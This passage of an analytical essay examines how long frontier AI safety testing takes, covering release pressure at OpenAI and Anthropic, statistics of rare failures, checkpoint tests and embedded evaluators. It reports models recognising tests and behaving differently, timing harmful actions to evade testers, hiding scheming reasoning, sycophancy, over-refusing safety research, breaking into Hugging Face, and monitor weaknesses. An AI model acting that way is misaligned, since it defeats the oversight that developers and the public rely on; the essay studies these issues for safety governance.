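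METR's deeper investigation the following month was less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR needed non-public data and staff interviews to reach that finding, which a better automated audit of the models would not have produced.

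METR also published its review late, on November 5, 113 days after July 15. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. The delay didn't hold up a release, because METR was only reviewing a risk report. But if a release had to wait for a review this thorough, the wait would be longer than the gap between Anthropic's recent internal models.

AI could have helped METR with the analysis, but it would have done much less to speed up the interviews or the negotiations over confidential evidence. METR would still have had to settle what it could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions partly by saying that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat.

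The release decision is also quick to make, but it is hard to automate because a person still has to take responsibility for the result. A model can summarise the evidence in minutes.

### Does testing become the bottleneck?

One view is that testing will increasingly hold back development. Capability research often gets quick feedback, such as whether the code runs or the benchmark score rises. Chen and colleagues expect progress in alignment to continue, but worry that it could be slower than progress in capabilities because subtle failures take a long time to observe. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing, data or new ideas that would stop capabilities advancing over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. If development keeps accelerating but the slowest tests don't get faster, those tests will limit the pace of development wherever developers wait for them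 to finish.

Some researchers want the pace of development to depend on progress in assessment. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each developer would adopt limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using pre-training loss, which doesn't reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning.

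The opposing view is that testing is a kind of research, so the models that speed up development will also speed up testing. Better models are better at auditing, reading transcripts and fixing faults. Anthropic presents automated alignment research as a way for safety work to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Low cost also supports this view. At $4 an hour each, a developer could run dozens of automated researchers around the clock for less than it pays a few people.

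The evidence so far suggests that automation would shorten testing for faults that people already know how to measure, but would do little to shorten long tasks, human trials or the search for failures that nobody has seen before. The overall effect will depend on how models change. If new models mainly do familiar things better, testers can reuse old tests and automation will shorten the stage considerably. But the models of 2026 have also begun to work alone for long periods and to find ways around restrictions, and both call for slower tests.

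Testing becomes the bottleneck only if developers wait for it to finish. A company with a 30-day development cycle whose slow tests take three weeks could keep to its schedule by running only the fast ones.

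## Does pressure to release sooner make safety assessment worse?

Pressure to release sooner probably makes safety assessment worse, but the evidence is indirect. Staff and outside testers have repeatedly described pressure to finish safety tests faster, especially at OpenAI. In the best-documented cases where testing time was short, the main problem was that testers did not run certain tests or could not reach a conclusion in time. There is much less evidence that a dangerous model passed because its testing was short. More time helps when testers know what to look for, but it does little when no test covers the problem or when the model detects that it is being tested.

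### Reports of pressure

The first detailed account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before these tests began, and testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week, despite complaints from staff. That week doesn't include outside red teaming, which had started in March.

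A representative of the preparedness team told the paper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in the weeks before and had scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming, so a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to cancel the launch. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

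On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened the time for safety testing its models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the models and that the work had become less thorough. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person who knew about the testing of o3, then unreleased: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

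When the newspaper contrasted this with six months for GPT-4, it was probably comparing one tester's access with a whole testing campaign. Its more specific criticism was that OpenAI had skipped some tests on its newer models. OpenAI had committed to using *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrow set of examples, to test for misuse. A tester might train a model on biology data to see how much help a determined attacker could get from it. These tests need custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, the company gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

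Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test, and they did not limit the complaint to OpenAI. Their statements and the 2025 report both come largely from anonymous sources, and evaluators have an interest in asking for more time. However, the OpenAI representative's account confirms the main facts of the GPT-4o launch.

Outside evaluators have little power to refuse a short testing period. If one turns down three days of access, the developer can still release the model with one fewer outside test. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and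 it has publicly criticised short tests.

### OpenAI's reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said it had automated some tests, which let it spend less time on them. A former technical employee had called it bad practice to test a checkpoint other than the one released, and OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models. OpenAI also said there was no agreed standard on fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and was open about its methods.

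The point about automation is reasonable, since software can run a fixed set of questions in hours. But it doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning, which was that OpenAI had not done certain tests at all. OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss four months later show that such tests were possible for a model of that period.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, notes in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. Outsiders therefore had no way to check whether automation had made up for the lost time or OpenAI was testing less.

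### The sycophantic update

Thirteen days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed three kinds of check:

- *Offline evaluations*, which score a model's answers on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
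- In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The model's scores were good but experts felt a vague unease about it, and OpenAI went with the scores, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the judgment of people who had talked to the model.

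Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings to judge whether a new version is better, so another week of A/B testing could have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Giving the experts time might have been more useful, because once someone suspects that a model is too agreeable, it takes little work to write a few hundred false or foolish statements and count how often the model agrees with them.

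OpenAI doesn't blame a deadline, so this case is weak evidence about the effects of release pressure. The case does show that an assessment can fail without any known shortage of time. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good.

### What longer tests have found

The most direct evidence that longer testing helps comes from GPT-4. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the work told the Financial Times that testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months. If so, a two-week test with the same people and methods would have missed them.

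But this is one anonymous recollection, and the published version doesn't identify the capability. Testers in 2022 also had to work out what to look for in a new kind of model. Once they had found the problem, checking for it in the next model would have taken much less time. So the GPT-4 case supports long tests of models with new kinds of ability more strongly than it supports long tests of every update.

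In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic faced the question of how long to test the model. Senior safety staff told Amodei they were worried that, without the right safeguards, it could help people create bioweapons. The company was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, members of Anthropic's red team, who were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, began testing the model in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts.

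The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei says he told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." They took almost a week and concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, it had not reached AI Safety Level 3, the level at which a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Anthropic released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

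Here the pressure to hurry came partly from the testers themselves, and Amodei, the chief executive, resisted it. The extra testing took about four days, and Anthropic still released the model. Nobody can say whether a sleepless 72-hour test would have reached the same conclusion, but a wrong one could have been harmful, either by letting a dangerous model out or by holding back a safe one. The account comes largely from Amodei, who has reason to present the decision favourably.

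METR's work on o3 suggests that a short test can underestimate what a model can do. In a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds. It expected that more elicitation could bring out higher performance on the benchmarks, so its results probably understated o3's capabilities. Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it because it can lead a developer to choose safeguards that are too weak.

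But METR's next major evaluation for OpenAI, of GPT-5, shows that time was not the only limit. By METR's count, the o3 and GPT-5 evaluations each took three weeks, yet its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward" in assessing the risk of losing control of a model. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the test results could be misleading, and its answers made METR more confident in the results.

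METR could draw stronger conclusions in about the same amount of time when it had more information. Its methods had also improved, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference. The approach depends on the developer answering honestly, and METR warned that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had at most 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In a statement that Anthropic published in the system card, Apollo said its preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment. However, the model often said it suspected it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or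 against the model's alignment.

Apollo handled this well by declining to give a verdict. An evaluator under pressure could have misled readers by reporting that it had found no egregious misalignment and letting them take that as good news. But the release went ahead on schedule, so Anthropic and the public had less outside evidence than a completed assessment would have given them. If evaluators are honest about what they could not do, a short window makes an assessment less complete but not false.

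UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage of safety research in its tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed the models two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. The newer model was better at recognising tests even though it mentioned them less often, so someone with time for only the first measurement would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

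UK AISI could reach a result in three days because it asked a narrow question and already had the tasks. Apollo needed a new method, and even 20 business days might not have been enough to build one. Developing such methods between releases would be more useful than adding a few days to each testing window.

### How many runs does it take to see a rare behaviour?

For a simple kind of failure, one can calculate what extra time is worth. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, each run is independent, and testers notice every failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

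1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Testers need about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where *p* is the probability that it occurs in a given run. For a behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, that means about 30,000 runs. With 10,000 runs, the chance is only 63%.

The table assumes that an evaluator can run and check 3,000 short conversations a day.

| How often the behaviour occurs | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 10 days | 20 days |
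|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 59% | 88% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 9% | 19% | 26% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Extending a test from three days to ten makes it much more likely to catch the behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. It makes almost no difference for the most common behaviour in the table, which three days would catch anyway, or for the rarest, which even 20 days would probably miss. Yet a failure that happens once in a million conversations can still occur often in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had only one conversation a week, such a failure would occur about 500 times a week.

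More computing power can shorten testing that uses short conversations, because many can run at the same time. Long tasks can still take months. If each run takes eight hours and the developer allows 30 at once, 30,000 runs would take 8,000 hours, or about 11 months. One of METR's time-horizon measurements uses roughly 1,000 runs, which gives a 95% chance of observing a behaviour only if it occurs at least once in about 330 runs.

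A large number of runs can also make an audit seem more thorough than it is. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries. If these were independent, the audit would have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in about 33,000 queries. But the queries came from only about 750 starting instructions. If a failure depends on the situation an instruction describes, the audit tried about 750 situations and could reliably catch only failures that occur in at least one situation in 250. Anthropic says the audit is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

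Reviewers also have to recognise the failure. If they spot only half of the cases, they need 60,000 runs instead of 30,000 for the same chance of catching one. In an exercise with deliberately misaligned models, Anthropic found that its audit scores alone couldn't reliably separate dangerous models from merely erratic ones, and people had to read the transcripts. If 30,000 runs turn up no failures, the behaviour may still exist, but its rate is unlikely to be above one in 10,000 in situations like those tested.

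### When more days do not help

The calculation does not hold if the model behaves differently in tests. In another of UK AISI's checks, Opus 4.6 recognised a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5% of the time when asked. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognised tests at that rate and behaved well whenever it did. Detecting a failure that occurred in one real conversation in 10,000 would then take about 55,000 test runs. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the failure.

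A model might also misbehave so rarely, or choose its moments so carefully, that ordinary testing would miss it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for this ability with an evaluation in which the model has to time harmful actions so that testers don't catch them. The company was less confident in the results because it could not get the model to show its full ability, and it had no alternative test ready. UK AISI gave a similar warning about its own search for sabotage.

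Access to the model's internals can help evaluators more than extra time. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to evaluation awareness and suppressed them during testing. When they suppressed one of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. An evaluator who can only send the model messages cannot run this experiment, no matter how long they have access.

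A new kind of test can also reveal problems that repeating existing tests would miss. In a small pilot, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate a computer through its graphical interface. The model filled in a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas, a kind of misuse that was absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5, which had been public for more than two months when Opus 4.6 was released, produced similar results in the same environment. The weakness had probably been there all along, and running the text tests for longer would not have exposed it.

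Extra time is most useful when testers can build on what they have just learned. In one open-ended audit of Opus 4.6, 20 automated auditors worked in parallel, and a model used their findings to propose 20 new lines of investigation for the next 20 auditors. This cycle repeated about 50 times. It helped show that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help making controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. Stopping after five rounds would have cut the number of investigations from about 1,000 to about 100 and left much less chance to follow up odd results.

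Extra testing time helps when something goes wrong. If METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had ended a week earlier, around the time of the bug warning, METR would have lost most of its evidence.

### The case for releasing sooner

Delaying a release also makes users wait for a better product, and the company may lose customers and income to a less careful rival. A new model can also be better for safety work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 refused 14% of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, compared with about 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. Longer testing would have delayed safety researchers' access to the more helpful model.

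Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Longer testing can increase the risk of such incidents unless the test environment is secure.

Releasing a model gradually also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. OpenAI argues that real use helps it notice subtle changes, and it recognised the problem with the sycophantic update within about two days of completing the rollout. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began returning everyone to the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI had gone from a small trial to all users in two days. If it had paused at 1% of its 500 million weekly users, the update would have reached 5 million people while it watched for problems. A gradual release also works only if someone measures the right thing, which the A/B test had already failed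 to do.

A gradual release can reveal some harms too late to undo them. OpenAI could withdraw an update that flattered people, but a developer can't take back weapon instructions that a user already has, or model weights it has already published. Long tests before release make the most sense for these irreversible harms. As a rough rule, another week of testing is worthwhile if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the loss from a week's delay. If that chance is 1%, the harm has to be more than 100 times the loss. A plausible contribution to a pandemic would easily justify the extra week, unlike a slightly annoying tone.

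It is hard to estimate the chance that another week of testing would change the release decision. None of the cases above compares a short test of a model with a long one by a similar team, so they cannot show how much more testers miss when their time is cut by a given amount. Developers and evaluators could learn more by recording the day of testing on which they made each important finding, and any serious problem that appeared only after release. After a dozen models, these records would show whether the second and third weeks of testing usually turn up anything important.

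## Can testing be spread through training instead of left to the end?

Much of the testing can be spread through training. A developer can test checkpoints while training continues, have outside evaluators work inside the company all year, or let a small group use a model while testing goes on. Each of these can shorten the wait before a public launch. But the finished model still needs some tests of its own, and evaluators still have to do most of the work moved out of the final weeks.

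### Hobbhahn's argument

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks the weeks before release are the wrong time for outside testing. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, in a post that Axios quoted. He argues that a capable model with aims its developer did not intend could do damage during training or in the company's own tests. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that testing itself can cause harm.

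The argument is convincing for harms that need only a capable model and something it can damage. Models in training already use tools and real computers, and staff often use a model long before its release.

This argument is much less convincing for misuse by the public. Someone who wants help making a weapon cannot ask a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, so that danger still arises at release. Earlier testing also has limits. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that it would help, as would tighter sandboxes and monitoring, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container.

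### How a safety margin works

A checkpoint that passes a test may fail it after another month of training. A developer that relies on checkpoint tests therefore has to include a safety margin for later gains in capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, scheduled tests during training according to *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold margin, so that its tests would give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

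Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and it passes. The next test comes at 396 units, and the model fails, 204 units before the danger point. If training uses compute at a steady rate and takes 90 days to reach 600 units, those 204 units last about 31 days, so a three-week evaluation can run while training continues and still leave time to stop.

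If tests come at every *k*-fold increase and the margin is *b*-fold, the model can still grow by a factor of at least *b*/*k* after the first failed test. Here that is 6/4, or 1.5. If the margin were smaller than the interval, a model could pass one test and develop a dangerous ability before the next.

Scheduling tests by compute only works if ability grows fairly predictably with compute. A better scaffold or a short period of extra training can add a lot of ability with very little compute, so Anthropic also planned to test every three months, however much compute it had used.

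### What the safety policies say

Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Neither framework specified a numerical margin. A sixfold interval would need a margin of more than sixfold to leave any time for the tests.

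METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. All except those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA covered when or how often to test, usually before deployment, during training and after deployment. The version of Anthropic's policy it compared kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

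The second version of OpenAI's framework relies more on a model's ability than on its compute. Its rules for models at the "Critical" level also apply during development, but they protect people only if OpenAI tests often enough to notice when a model reaches that level.

The policies are looser about who does the testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording throughout the twelve frameworks. They scored the frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The scores cover only written policies. A company may test more often than its policy requires,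 but outsiders can't hold it to a margin it hasn't published.

### Why checkpoint tests can mislead

An early checkpoint can look less capable than the final model because it hasn't finished training, and worse behaved because it hasn't had most of its alignment training. A developer can allow for both by testing several checkpoints and tracking how the results change.

The trend across checkpoints sometimes reveals behaviour that a test of the finished model would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) describes research by Apollo in which signs of scheming grew during training and could then disappear from view, because the model stopped writing its reasoning down or learned to phrase it innocently. The paper also reports that during one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested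 rose from 2% to more than 20%. Someone who tested only the final checkpoint could not tell whether that behaviour was new, growing or fading.

But a checkpoint test can miss a serious problem. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not find severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", although the same checkpoint was very willing to join a simulated cyberattack.

Another problem with repeating a test is that if a developer runs the same tests on every checkpoint, adjusts training after failures, and stops when most tests pass, the released model will pass almost by definition. Suppose a flawed checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over 20 such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The chance rises if the adjustments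 teach the model to pass the test without removing the fault.

The usual remedy is to hold some tests back and run them only on the finished model. However, a held-back test is fully useful only once. If the model fails and the developer retrains it until it passes, the test has become part of training and the developer needs a new one. Outside evaluators can keep their tests secret from the developer, but then they have to run them after training ends. Some testing therefore has to be left to the end, however much the developer does earlier.

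### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a written safety case should come before further frontier training runs. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models usually rest on one of three claims: the model is unable to do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try.

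Before a training run there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue from earlier models and forecasts. That makes it hard to claim that the new model will lack a dangerous ability, especially if the run is meant to produce a more capable model. A claim about safeguards is easier to support, because the developer can have existing models attack the sandboxes and monitors it plans to use, then fix the weaknesses they find before the new model exists.

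A safety case required before training could catch dangers that a pre-release test would catch too late, but it could also slow development more. If the developer needs two weeks to finish and review the case after the evidence from the last model comes in, and can't start training until then, every model cycle takes two weeks longer. The delay shrinks if staff can write most of the case while they prepare data and chips for the run. The proposal also depends on who judges the case, because a company that approves its own has a strong reason to find it convincing.

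### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

The pilot found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some left certain activity unmonitored, and others made the monitors easier to fool. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator who could only send the model messages from outside would probably have missed it. But the pilot was small and examined only some of the monitoring, and METR's account does not mention any test of whether staff dealt with alerts quickly enough.

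In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI, working from the company's offices. They planned two days on site but needed six. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis alone used about $400,000 worth of model access. Working on site gave them better information than a remote reviewer would have had, but they still lacked enough time and full access.

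Charnock and colleagues compare three possible lengths for such assessments:

- A *fixed* period is easy to plan, but the evaluators may have to leave with questions still open.
- A *flexible* period ends when the evaluators have met agreed criteria. The two sides may disagree about when that is, and nobody is watching between one assessment and the next.
- A *continuous* presence costs the most, but the evaluators can follow changes as they happen and check whether repairs last.

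Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. Other industries already have similar continuous oversight. For example, US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

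Their case rests on these comparisons and on two short engagements. Nobody has yet tested whether a permanent team at an AI company finds more than a team that visits every few months. Still, a periodic review can quickly go out of date if the developer changes its internal systems every few weeks. A more practical objection is that few organisations can do this work, and evaluators who spend the year inside one company cannot also run pre-deployment tests for the others.

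### What Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. By the end of November, each company had an arrangement with a six-person team. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those at OpenAI.

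| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced October 15 | Signed November 16 |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's September pledge | Four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, plus talks with researchers |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI does not select |
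| Publication | No veto over findings on risk; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR is the only one of Anthropic's outside evaluators with this level of access. Anthropic is creating three tiers, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company is also talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

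METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is separate from this arrangement, as co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out in a statement that ETV Bharat published, but it gives an idea of how much work deeper access takes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, nine times as much as the March pilot. Deep access lets an evaluator reach a better-informed conclusion, but Anthropic's redactions still kept the public from checking METR's.

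OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, partly to monitor training runs. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried this during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI says these assessments complement its safety cases. Outside checks of such claims would partly address the worry that the company is judging its own argument.

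Under one unusually strict condition, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. An assessment limited to checkpoints that OpenAI selects could miss a problem in the others.

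### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

People who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see its problems as the staff do. They also depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic, for example, can decide whether METR's staff keep their desks and laptops next year. Experts told Reuters they are concerned about the companies choosing their own reviewers.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's coworkers outside the company should regularly review its findings. They also propose that evaluators wait before joining one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. This would be similar to a United States rule that bars some senior bank examiners from taking paid work for a year from a bank they have supervised. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

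The company would still choose its own evaluator. Changing that would require an outside body with the power to appoint one, or a legal requirement that a company could not meet by choosing its own reviewer. Amodei lists embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation.

### Staged release as a test

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a limited group, watches what happens, and then decides whether to give it to more people. This produces far more varied use than a test team can. Charnock and colleagues note that some worrying behaviour may appear only in situations unlike any in training. They describe looking for it by having models score large numbers of transcripts and people read a small sample.

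Early users can expose rare misbehaviour sooner than an evaluator can. If 1,000 of them each have 20 conversations a day, and a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations, or 15 days, for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. The evaluator in the earlier example, who could check 3,000 conversations a day, would need 100 days.

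But in those 15 days, the model would be expected to misbehave about three times with real users. Even the first stage of a staged release exposes real users to the model, so tests for severe and irreversible harm have to come before that stage.

Anthropic lowered the risk of misuse by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, but it also learned less about how attackers would use the model, because a vetted partner has little reason to spend a week looking for a jailbreak. The developer still needs red teamers to do that, or it will first face determined attackers at the general release.

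### Which delays disappear and which only move

The earlier worked schedule took 15 working days. If the evaluators had already tested a late checkpoint during training, they would have a working connection and a suitable set-up, and would have found and repaired the five faulty tasks. The final window would no longer need three days for preparation and three for repairs and repeat runs, leaving nine days for the main runs, the reading and the report. The evaluators would still spend those six days, and probably more if they tested several checkpoints, but the release would not have to wait for them.

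| Method | Delay it removes | Delay it only moves |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Waiting after training for access, set-up and repairs to the tests | Evaluators' work, which they do earlier and partly repeat on the final model |
| Embedded evaluators | Negotiating terms for each model; waiting for staff to answer questions | Staff time, which comes out of other evaluations |
| Staged release | The wait for the first users | The wait for everyone else |
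| Safety case before training | Some late holds, if it exposes weak safeguards early | Review time, from before release to before training, where it can delay the next model |

Charnock and colleagues likewise argue that tests on training runs can go on alongside training without lengthening the development cycle. They suggest starting with a method that needs few resources, in which evaluators supply tests and developers run them on their own checkpoints.

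Testing during training may save the most time by letting developers fix faults while training continues. If a checkpoint test finds a fault that takes 20 days to fix and training has 40 days left, the fix may not delay the release. If the same fault is found only after training, it could delay the release by 20 days or more.

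## How much testing time do laws, codes and governments ask for?

None of the rules in the table requires developers to test a model for a fixed number of days before release. The two main official figures come from schemes that are both voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as an appropriate time for most evaluations. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days.

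| Rule or proposal | Days | What the days cover | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days, as an example | An evaluation team's work, from designing tests to analysing results | No, but the law behind it is |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 | Government access before "trusted partners" get the model | No |
| May 2026 draft of that order | Up to 90 | Government access before release | Never signed |
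| Technology companies' counter-proposal | 14 | Government access before release | No |
| US request to test models before the UK does | None reported | The order of testing | No |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | None | Disclosure and incident reports | Yes |

### Twenty business days in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose models pose *systemic risk*, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act by other means.

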